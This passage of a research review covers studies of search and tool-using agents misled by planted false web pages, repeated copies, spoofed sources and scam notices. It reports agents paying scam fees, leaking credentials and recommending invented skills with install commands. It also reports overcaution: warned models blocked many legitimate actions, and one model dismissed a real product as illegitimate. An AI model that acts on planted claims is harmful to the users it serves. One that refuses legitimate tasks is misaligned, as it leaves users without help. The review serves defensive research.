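The studies also seem to disagree about the effect of adding more false sources. On Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 39% with one false source to 55% with two that agreed and 77% with three, while repeating a single institutional page made little difference. A good reasoner would respond in roughly this way if the sources were independent. But one unknown page was enough to mislead the model in 39% of cases, and the model didn't detect that one attacker had written all three agreeing sources.

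Zhu and colleagues found almost no increase as they added false documents. Their agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports after one document, 61.0% after three and 58.3% after five. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which they tested separately, behaved more like Gemini 3 Flash. Its rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted invented claims 88.1% of the time when one result in ten was false and at least 98.0% of the time when five were. Extra false pages can add little when the first has already misled the model, so the findings may differ partly because the rates with one false page differed.

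Copies of a false claim can also do harm by taking up space in the search results. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) studied this with agents that could search Wikipedia up to four times and received only three passages per search. The researchers added paraphrased copies of one false claim and left the passage containing the right answer in the collection. In their main comparison of four agents, one copy overturned 29 to 48% of previously correct answers, and eight copies overturned 58 to 66%.

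Yang and colleagues then split the results by whether the agent had retrieved the passage with the right answer. Agents that had retrieved it gave the false answer 27 to 39% of the time with one copy in the collection and 25 to 34% with eight, so the additional copies made no clear difference. Agents that hadn't retrieved it gave the false answer 70 to 85% of the time with eight copies. The copies misled agents mostly by keeping them from retrieving the right passage. The share of runs that found it fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight. The runs that found it despite eight copies may have involved easier questions, so the comparison probably makes the agents' judgment look somewhat better than it is.

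This helps explain why repeating a page had so little effect in SearchGEO. Three copies in a list of ten results leave room for seven real ones, whereas eight copies can fill the first two searches and most of the third when each search returns only three results.

Adding copies of a true claim to a collection shortens an agent's search about as much as adding copies of a false one. An agent called Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question in the original collection, 1.89 with eight false copies and 1.91 with eight true ones. It stopped when a passage stated an answer, true or false. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the usual training method, which rewards an agent for matching the reference answer and gives the same score for a wrong answer as for saying that it doesn't know. Before they trained a model this way, it declined to answer 47% of questions whose evidence they had deleted,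 and afterwards it declined only 3 to 14%. The models tested were fairly small open ones, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest was no more resistant to false claims than the one with 7 billion.

### What further searching achieves

GPT-5.4 also stopped early in *DRNOISE*. In that benchmark, no truthful document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from records. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can find the answer by combining a directory, the certificates' expiry dates and the delivery records. The planted document is a short trade review that names the wrong supplier.

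GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document and at least one truthful record in all 100 tasks. But it searched 4.5 times on average, compared with 7.1 without the false document, and it collected a complete chain of records in only 16 tasks, compared with 45. It answered 12 tasks correctly. When the researchers put all the relevant records into the prompt along with the false document, it answered 91 correctly.

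That result fits the one from Yang and colleagues and suggests that poor searching is a bigger problem than poor judgment. But in a few of the runs that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it, as GPT-5 sometimes did in the invented worlds. Even when one document stated the correct answer outright, GPT-5.4 got only 63 tasks right, well short of 91.

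More searching helps when agents do it. *SafeSearch* tested 17 models on 300 cases covering five risks, including misinformation, advertising and prompt injection. GPT-4.1-mini produced the unsafe result in 90.5% of cases when it answered from a single search, 77.8% when it could write its own queries and 57.4% in the deep-research design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate with self-written queries, at 4.6%.

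The size of the search allowance made no difference by itself. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide when to stop, its ASR was about 74% whether it was allowed three, six or nine searches. When the researchers forced it to use them all, ASR fell to 50%, 44% and 37% respectively. Much of the deep-research design's advantage seems to come from using more of its allowance, because the simpler design did better at every allowance when it was forced to use all its searches.

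Misinformation was the hardest of the five risks to reduce. Moving GPT-4.1-mini from a single search to the deep-research design cut its prompt-injection rate from 88.9% to 9.4%, but lowered its misinformation rate only from 96.7% to 77.2%. Reminding models in the prompt that websites may be unreliable had little effect.

These rates are for cases selected to be difficult. SafeSearch's developers kept a case only if the unreliable page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and discarded about four fifths of the misinformation cases they had drafted. At least some of the remaining questions are also about things that don't exist, such as a migraine drug called Neurozap, so an agent that searched for better evidence would find nothing about them.

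The time left for research also mattered in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the false documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they saw them partway through, and 85.5% when they saw them just before writing. Later research apparently displaced some of the false material, but agents often adopted the false conclusion even when they had the whole investigation to correct it.

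All of these figures may overstate how much searching would help against a determined attacker. SafeSearch put its unreliable page only in the first set of results, and Shah and Ozgur did the same with their false article. Later searches didn't return the planted page, so an agent could dilute the false claim by continuing to search. A seller with a small network of sites can also publish pages for the obvious follow-up questions.

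Bi and colleagues tested ten agents on 120 shopping questions. They mixed 770 false pages about invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real ones, so any search could return more false pages. They presented the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside an ordinary guide or review, and with apparent support from ratings, certificates and test reports. Agents that could search and open pages recommended the invented brands less often than models that received a fixed set of documents. But they weren't consistently better at recognising which evidence was false, and recognition got worse as the apparent support improved. A prompt that urged caution made agents look for independent evidence more often, but agents that were already considering an invented brand seldom dropped it as a result.

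## What makes a model believe one document over another, or over its own knowledge?

A search agent that has read a true page and a false one has to choose between them or fall back on its stored knowledge. Search experiments seldom show why it chose as it did, because the pages differ in wording, number, apparent source and rank at once. In studies of knowledge conflict, researchers give a model a question and a few passages directly, change one feature, and see whether the answer changes.

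### One passage against stored knowledge

Early studies found models hard to mislead. Their false passages came from swapping a name in a true one, which produced sentences that called London the capital of the USA and also placed the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT still answered Washington. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, showed that much of this resistance was due to clumsy forgery. They had eight models answer questions from memory, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage in support of a different answer. On questions about named people, places and works, GPT-4 kept its original answer only 8.9% of the time after reading two such passages, and ChatGPT did so 3.7% of the time. (These figures leave out cases in which the model chose neither answer.)

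A single passage supporting the model's first answer made a large difference. GPT-4 kept that answer 65.4% of the time when shown one supporting and one opposing passage, and 50.3% of the time when shown one supporting and two opposing. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which may be unfair. A supporting and an opposing passage of equal strength cancel out, so a reader with good grounds for its first answer should keep it. The effect of passage order is harder to justify, because order is not evidence of truth. PaLM 2 kept its answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% of the time when the opposing passage came first.

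*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how the size of a falsehood and the model's confidence affect whether the model follows a document. The study used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each came with a genuine excerpt containing the answer, which was then altered to be wrong by varying amounts. On questions the model answered correctly without the excerpt, GPT-4o followed a wrong excerpt 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

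These averages combine subtle errors with absurd ones, and the models treated the two differently. One question was about the maximum daily dose of a drug, which is 30 mg. Without an excerpt, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when an excerpt gave that figure, but kept 20 mg when the excerpt gave 300 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

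The model's confidence in its own answer mattered less. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model gave to the words of the answer it produced without the excerpt. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the excerpt, depending on the subject. At that rate, a completely certain model would be only 10 to 45 points less likely to follow a document than a completely uncertain one. Models are more likely to resist a claim when it is implausible or when they are confident in their own answer, but an attacker can choose a plausible lie and a subject on which models are unsure.

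### Why developers want models to defer

Making models rely more on their own knowledge would lose much of the benefit of retrieval. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 47% of questions correctly on its own and 94% with a correct excerpt. On news questions, the excerpt raised its score from 9% to 97%. Zhurekbay and colleagues point out that the tendency their attack exploits is useful when a document is more recent than the model's training. A company's assistant also has to follow private files, such as this week's price list, that no model could have learned in training.

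Wu and colleagues tested a correction in which the system answered once with the excerpt and once without, then kept the answer the model was more confident in, after adjusting for the fact that models are nearly always confident when they have a document. For GPT-4o, this cut the rate of following false excerpts from 30.4% to 10.7% on the paper's summary measure, but raised the rate of ignoring correct excerpts from 2.1% to 8.5%. At those rates, the correction would reduce errors overall only if false documents caused more than about a quarter of the conflicts. ClashEval deliberately includes many false excerpts, but in a well-kept document collection, false documents may cause a much smaller share of conflicts.

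Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, distinguish four cases by whether the document and the model's stored knowledge are each right. The model should use both when both are right, follow the right one when only one is, and decline to answer when neither is. Their test set of 36,266 multiple-choice questions covers all four cases, and they report that existing models and RAG methods do not handle all four well.

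The last case may be too much to expect of a model. One example concerns the processor in the iPhone 16, which came out after the models' training data ended. The model should believe the genuine document, which says A18, but reply that it doesn't know when given the altered one, which says A17. Unless the altered text contains signs of tampering, a model with no knowledge of the phone can't tell which document is genuine. It needs a second source, and making it more or less trusting in general can't substitute for one.

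### Before and after the training cutoff

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), the most recent successor to these studies, tested six later models on 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage, a false one that supported a planted answer, and an inconclusive one. About half of the events took place before the models' training data ended, and the rest after.

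The ordinary prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. A second prompt told it to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base its decision primarily on the passage. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the planted answer after reading a false passage.

| Model | Earlier events, ordinary prompt | Earlier events, checking prompt | Later events, ordinary prompt | Later events, checking prompt |
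| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6 | 60.9 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer for 43% of earlier events but 92% of later ones. Without any passage, it answered 78% of the questions about earlier events, while no model could answer more than 10% of those about later events. GPT-5.1's resistance therefore came mostly from already knowing the answer. This fits Zhurekbay and colleagues' explanation of why GPT-5.5 is weak against supposed updates.

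The 92% result is not clear evidence of credulity. The model had one plausible passage, no contrary evidence, and an instruction to output only the answer, so it could not add that the claim came from a single unnamed source. The 43% result is harder to defend because the model usually had better evidence of its own.

Prompting models to check the passage made all five that Lai and Huang tested on earlier events more credulous. When asked whom Joe Biden nominated as US health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini answered correctly without a passage, and also with a false passage and the ordinary prompt. When the prompt told it to check the false passage, it gave the planted name, Julian Castro.

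A further test on 902 of the later questions suggests why. o4-mini gave the planted answer 82.3% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 97.3% when the prompt told it to prefer the passage without checking, and 95.6% when the check was added. The increase apparently came from telling the model to prefer the passage. The check asked whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent with itself, which a competent forgery would be. The prompts also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of either instruction.

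Checking also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about earlier events from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. It therefore accepted false passages more often than true ones. Differences in how the passages were written may partly explain this. On later events, with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 gave 92.0% of the false answers and 86.9% of the true ones, which suggests that the false passages stated their answers more plainly.

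A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On earlier events, this restored 83 to 99% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point. The warning helped less on later events, where the model didn't already know the answer and had more need of a document. There it lowered o4-mini's rate of planted answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%.

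Developers also have reasons to train in the opposite direction. Lai and Huang score answers against the facts, whatever the prompt says about priority. They contrast this with FaithEval, an earlier benchmark with one task that rewards a model for following the supplied text even when it contradicts known facts. A model tuned for that task would probably do worse on FutureBench.

A model's stored knowledge is also an incomplete check on claims about obscure subjects. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Of the 32 models that answered from memory, the best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. GPT-5.5 did about as well. A model that remembers only one account could wrongly judge a document containing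 the other to be false. Many of the disagreements are as minor as the one over Mother Teresa's birth date, so the result is better evidence of gaps in memory than of serious errors.

### Relevance and signs of quality

A model has to choose between documents when a question is contested or when it has no answer of its own. Wan, Wallace and Klein studied this choice in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), using real web pages on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and told it to use only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

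The researchers then edited the paragraphs and measured the win rates again. Adding scientific references, adding more information or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph. Edits that made the text more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially, including one that only added an opening line saying the text was about the question.

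Preferring relevant paragraphs is reasonable, since they are often better evidence than vague ones, but a line that announces the topic adds no evidence. It was also somewhat reasonable for the models to ignore references, since they couldn't look them up and anyone can invent one. The larger problem is that retrievers also select for relevance, so an attacker can echo the question to make a page both easier to retrieve and more persuasive. This may help explain why crude restatements were so damaging in the pollution experiments of 2023.

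The models, which included GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, were all from 2023. Among the unedited paragraphs, a paragraph's similarity to the question predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4, which was probably the most capable. The effect may therefore be weaker in current models, though the experiment can't confirm that.

### Named sources

Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publishers, so their models received the text but not its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source alone. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other things. Each pair consisted of two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, with equally plausible values.

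The sources were fictional too, and included newspapers, government bodies such as the civil registry of an invented town, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals with ordinary names. The models therefore could not use stored knowledge or a real newspaper's reputation to decide which source to believe.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to choose answer A or answer B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter, first with no sources named and then with a source for each table. They defined source preference as the difference:

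source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 when the tables have no sources, and 0.70 when A's table is attributed to a government registry and B's to a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.50 removes any leaning towards A that has nothing to do with the source. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results over the whole collection.

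All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, the models overall favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals, and they treated private persons and social media users about equally. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A private person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

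This order is a sensible default when nothing else is known, but a single repetition could overturn it. The researchers set one government table against a social media answer with three kinds of extra support. The results table shows how far the average preference moved from its level when each side had one table.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 |
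| One table that names both users as its sources | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |

When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the government. When the same user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of users it came from.

This is an unusually direct measure of credulity, because a second copy of the same record from the same user has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so shouldn't change the answer.

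### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried warning the models, telling them to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. The warning reduced the effect of repetition but in most cases didn't restore the models' original ranking of sources.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for prompts without repetition, even when its own prompt repeated one of the tables. Training minimised this quantity:

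loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second penalises any change due to repetition. Training used 1,500 conflict pairs with newspapers and private persons as sources. The test used government bodies and social media users, which weren't in the student's training data.

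The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition. When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the effect fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2.

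These are large improvements, but they come from one small model and the same type of artificial table. As Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, deleting duplicates would have worked in their experiment. Real web pages repeat claims in different words, and the researchers don't know whether the training would carry over to such pages.

The experiment is also a poor guide to how frontier search agents behave. The models answered with one letter and no written reasoning, whereas an agent can report a disagreement, look for a third source or open the page a claim came from. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still gave it little probability, though Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4% when the tables had no sources. Newer agents may also respond differently to repetition, since in SearchGEO several distinct sources misled Gemini 3 Flash far more often than copies of one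 page did.

The labels in the experiment were also accurate by design. A table attributed to the registry did come from the registry, whereas on the web an attacker can write the label. An agent that trusted institutions more than individuals, but couldn't check that an institution existed, would be more easily fooled by a page from an invented research institute.

### Paraphrases and independent evidence

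Identical tables are an extreme form of repetition. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used ordinary web text on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. He recorded each model's unaided answer and then added documents that opposed it. On 200 of the questions, he compared the effect of distinct web pages with that of GPT-4o paraphrases of a single page.

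| Model | Answers reversed by distinct documents (%) | Answers reversed by paraphrases (%) | Distinct documents needed, on average | Paraphrases needed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 (smaller version) | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases of one page reversed more answers than distinct pages did in all four models, by 6 to 12 points. Among the answers that changed (last two columns), distinct pages worked faster. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct pages were more effective when the prompt contained one or two documents, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

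Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. This is plausible, but the two conditions may have differed in other ways. GPT-4o's rewriting could have made the text clearer and more direct than an average web page. Each question also had fewer than five pages per side on average, while the prompts could hold ten documents, so the distinct pages may have run out before the copies did. The result is better evidence that models fail to discount copies than that they prefer copies to independent evidence.

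When the prompt began with one document on each side, the models needed more additional evidence to change their answers. Further paraphrases quickly lost influence, while distinct documents kept more of theirs. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents consistently became more persuasive than paraphrases, reversing the earlier result. In the smaller models, paraphrases were still more persuasive in some cases. Retrieving a page that disagrees may therefore help a model discount copies, but it isn't a dependable safeguard.

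Asking a model what convinced it is not a reliable safeguard either. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would most change its decision, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one for 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents. Wan and colleagues had models rate paragraphs for persuasiveness and found little relation between the ratings and the paragraphs' win rates. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested did better. Asked directly which source was more credible, they expressed the same preference as their behaviour had shown, and more strongly, in 139 of 195 comparisons, but the opposite preference in 38.

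### Rating unfamiliar websites

A model might do better if it could recognise unreliable websites. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) gives examples of models rating sites they had not encountered in training. The reference ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets.

Llama 3.3 rated one unreliable site as low in credibility because it could find no information about it. Eldifrawi and colleagues call this unreliable reasoning, although caution about an unknown site is sensible. Other ratings were less justified. Llama rated another unreliable site, migrationcenter.co.uk, as medium, partly because the name suggested that it specialised in UK immigration. Gemma 3 rated the first site as medium and described it as an established Californian charity with a four-star review,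 details that the researchers say it made up. Gemma also rated a third unreliable site as high because of its owner's supposed doctorate and career in finance.

An attacker can choose a site name that suggests expertise. Invented details are worse, because they make a lack of evidence look like support. These are selected examples from two open-weight models, so they show how such ratings can go wrong but not how often. In an earlier audit of nine models by Yang and Menczer (2025), larger models tended to decline to rate obscure sites because they lacked information. The models' ratings agreed closely with one another (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately with experts' ratings (0.50). A second model's rating of a website may therefore add little, because the two models are likely to make the same mistakes.

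Eldifrawi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 60 sites that were either new or represented only by recent articles, with 20 sites each of low, medium and high credibility. It classified 56% correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Their own system, which checked each site's articles for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, classified 92% correctly. It had an advantage because they had trained it on other sites with ratings from the same organisation. It also needed enough articles from each site, since all 11 of its errors in another test were on sites with fewer than eight. A site created to carry one planted claim may have only a few articles, and an attacker could also publish a dozen accurate ones before planting the false claim.

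## Does distrusting a claim stop a model from acting on it?

A developer could have a model rate how credible a page is before relying on it. This helps only if a low rating changes what the model does next, which matters because agents now take actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models can take actions they recognise as risky. Models recognised more than 98% of risky actions, such as deleting a user's files without checking them, when the researchers described the actions in general terms. As agents in the same situations, they acted safely less than 26% of the time. The second figure is low partly because the researchers picked situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

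### Acting on notices rated untrustworthy

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap with false claims. They used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to write 196 false notices, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for payments or login details and resembled familiar scams. The other 117 were about logistics, such as a changed schedule, location or procedure.

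Five models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked the model to do what the notice called for. The model had simulated tools for submitting forms, sending payments and messages, and adding calendar events. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model issued a complete tool call containing the details that would cause the loss. The table gives the percentage of notices on which each model acted.

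| Model | False notices, no rating step | False notices, rating first | False notices the model rated 3 or lower | Genuine notices, rating first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 63 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 73 | 99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 67 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 | 89 |

Even when the models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases. Qwen3-14B acted on nearly every notice, but four of the five models were more likely to act on notices they had rated higher.

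Asking for a rating also changed how the models behaved. Without that step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for notices about payments and login details. Users rarely ask an assistant to rate a message before dealing with it, so the figures without the rating step are probably closer to ordinary use. A rating step is also a simple safeguard. Reminding a model of its own rating just before it acted cut harmful actions by another 16 points on average.

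Lowering a model's trust reduced harmful actions much less. Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to 395 false notices, including real attacks, without changing their claims or requests. The average trust rating fell by almost one point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

### Could the models have known?

One objection is that, for many of the logistics notices, nothing in the conversation showed that they were false. A model can't know, for example, whether a fictional college has moved an exam. The four open-weight models acted on 93 to 99% of these notices, but that alone is weak evidence of credulity.

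A low rating also doesn't always make it wrong to act. An action is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its expected loss, which means that:

odds that the claim is true > loss if it is false ÷ benefit if it is true

If a wrong calendar entry does about as much harm as a right one does good, the claim behind it only has to be more likely true than false to justify adding it. Giving someone a one-time bank code might do 100 times as much harm if the claim is false as good if it is true, so the odds that it is true would have to be better than 100 to 1. A sensible assistant would therefore be stricter about bank codes than about calendars. Gemini 3.6 Flash followed this pattern, acting on none of the notices about payments and login details but on 48% of the logistics notices. However, it had given the logistics notices an average rating of 1.70 out of 7. The ratings aren't probabilities,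 but an average that low is hard to read as "more likely true than false".

The objection doesn't apply to the notices that looked like scams. The four open-weight models acted on 34 to 99% of those they had rated 3 or lower. But these models are small and fairly old, so the results are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, tested newer models on scams that an agent could recognise. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites so that a warning sign, such as a fee for releasing a prize, appeared before the agent's final step. About half of the sites needed a sign added. Agents built on six models then tried to run errands on the sites. They took the harmful step in 11% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the rates for the other four models fell in between.

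When the researchers instead asked whether each site was legitimate or a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. They mislabeled at most 9% of legitimate sites as scams. The question invites suspicion, so these answers don't prove that the agents had noticed the problem during the task. But in 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent paid a site 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, even though it had noted that the fee was larger than the bonus.

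Agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They completed 28% of the scams involving payments but only 2% of those asking for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Somewhat older models had been less careful with secrets. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave four models a user's personal data and sent them to 91 fake sites. A prompt told the agents to stop and consider whether a site was safe before submitting anything. In sessions where an agent said the site looked suspicious, it still submitted critical data, such as a social security number, 35.9% of the time. Suspicion did lower the rate, which was about 30 points higher in the other sessions. Some of the sites also contained hidden instructions, so false claims don't account for all of these failures.

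### The user had asked for it

In *Beyond Belief*, the user explicitly asked for the harmful action. An assistant that overrode its user whenever it had doubts would be irritating, and the user might know something the model didn't.

Kanaan and colleagues tested this objection by changing the request so that the user forwarded the notice with the relevant details, such as an account number, and asked the assistant to handle it however it thought best. Across 391 false notices and real attacks, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Among notices that the models had rated 3 or lower, the rate of harmful actions fell from 67% to 27%.

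Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions fell from 28% to 1%, so its failures in the main test look more like obedience than credulity. The objection is weaker for the other four models, which still acted on 34 to 65% of the forwarded notices. Actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less likely to act on any notice rather than better at telling true notices from false ones.

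A user's request also does not justify continuing when the website changes the terms afterwards. In the ScamWorld tests, 354 of the deceived agents expressed some concern, and 317 of these cited the user's request as a reason to continue. Some treated a spending limit as approval for a fee the user did not know about. Agents that stopped often concluded that the request did not authorise the site's terms. Wu and colleagues caution that these are the agents' stated reasons and may not have caused the behaviour.

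### The price of caution

Warning a model about fraud can prevent many harmful actions, but it can also prevent legitimate ones. Kanaan and colleagues told the models that messages about urgent deadlines, account checks or fees are often fraudulent, and that they should verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, while its legitimate actions fell from 89% to 48%. Some of the drop in legitimate actions may have come from the model following the warning, since none of its tools could look anything up.

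Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are. It prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices but blocked 41 legitimate actions per 100 genuine ones. If one notice in 100 were false, then among 10,000 notices the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and block about 4,060 legitimate ones. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful action were about 185 times as bad as a blocked legitimate one. That might be true of a stolen bank code, but probably not of a wrong calendar entry.

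Distrust interferes less with legitimate tasks when a model can see evidence that separates true from false. In ScamWorld, a one-sentence warning that some sites may be scams cut deception by 24 points across three models and reduced completed errands on legitimate sites by only 3 points. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *CredLeakBench*, using emails that asked agents to log in to an account. When the user worded a request cautiously, agents could leave almost all legitimate tasks undone. But when the researchers supplied the services' real web addresses and told the agents to check them, most models leaked credentials less and completed more genuine logins. Agents were still poor at recovering from an attack. When an email contained a phishing link but the user did need to log in, they ignored the link and used the genuine address in at most 27.7% of cases.

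Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the requested action. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. The figures are percentages of cases in which the model acted, and those after training are averages of three runs.

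| Model and test | Attacks, before training | Attacks, after training | Genuine requests, before training | Genuine requests, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5 | 27.3 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2 | 70.9 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8 | 15.5 | 97.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6 | 43.8 | 97.5 | 99.0 |

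With the rating step, Llama became much safer with almost no downside, while Gemma improved even more but refused more genuine requests. Without that step, both models were far less protected, and Llama's improvement varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance. The training and the test used the same four tools, and the researchers didn't check whether the models had got worse at anything else.

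In a comparison group, training the same models only on genuine requests raised the rate of harmful actions to between 97% and 99%. Developers who teach a model to use tools using only genuine requests may be teaching it to act on whatever it reads.

### Invented skills and a real product

In SearchGEO, the benchmark of invented products, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini were the two most resistant models. Chen and colleagues then gave them a smaller test involving skills, which are add-ons that let an agent do a new job, such as booking travel or running a payroll. A bad recommendation could lead directly to a software installation, and a malicious skill could misuse whatever access the user has given the agent. The test ended with the recommendation, so no model installed anything.

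In the first ten tasks, models were asked for skills for OpenClaw, a free AI agent program. They saw either real search results alone or real results plus three false pages that all described the same invented skill.

| Search results and outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real results only: denied that OpenClaw or its skills were legitimate | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real results only: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
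| False pages added: recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4-mini printed the exact installation command every time. In a second set of 18 tasks, covering OpenClaw and two other agent products, it accepted 17 invented skills. The larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

GPT-5.4-mini endorsed only 2 of 264 planted claims in the main benchmark. If it resisted those by relying on stored knowledge, as Chen and colleagues suggest, it had little to rely on here, because the skills on the false pages were invented and OpenClaw had taken its current name only in late January 2026.

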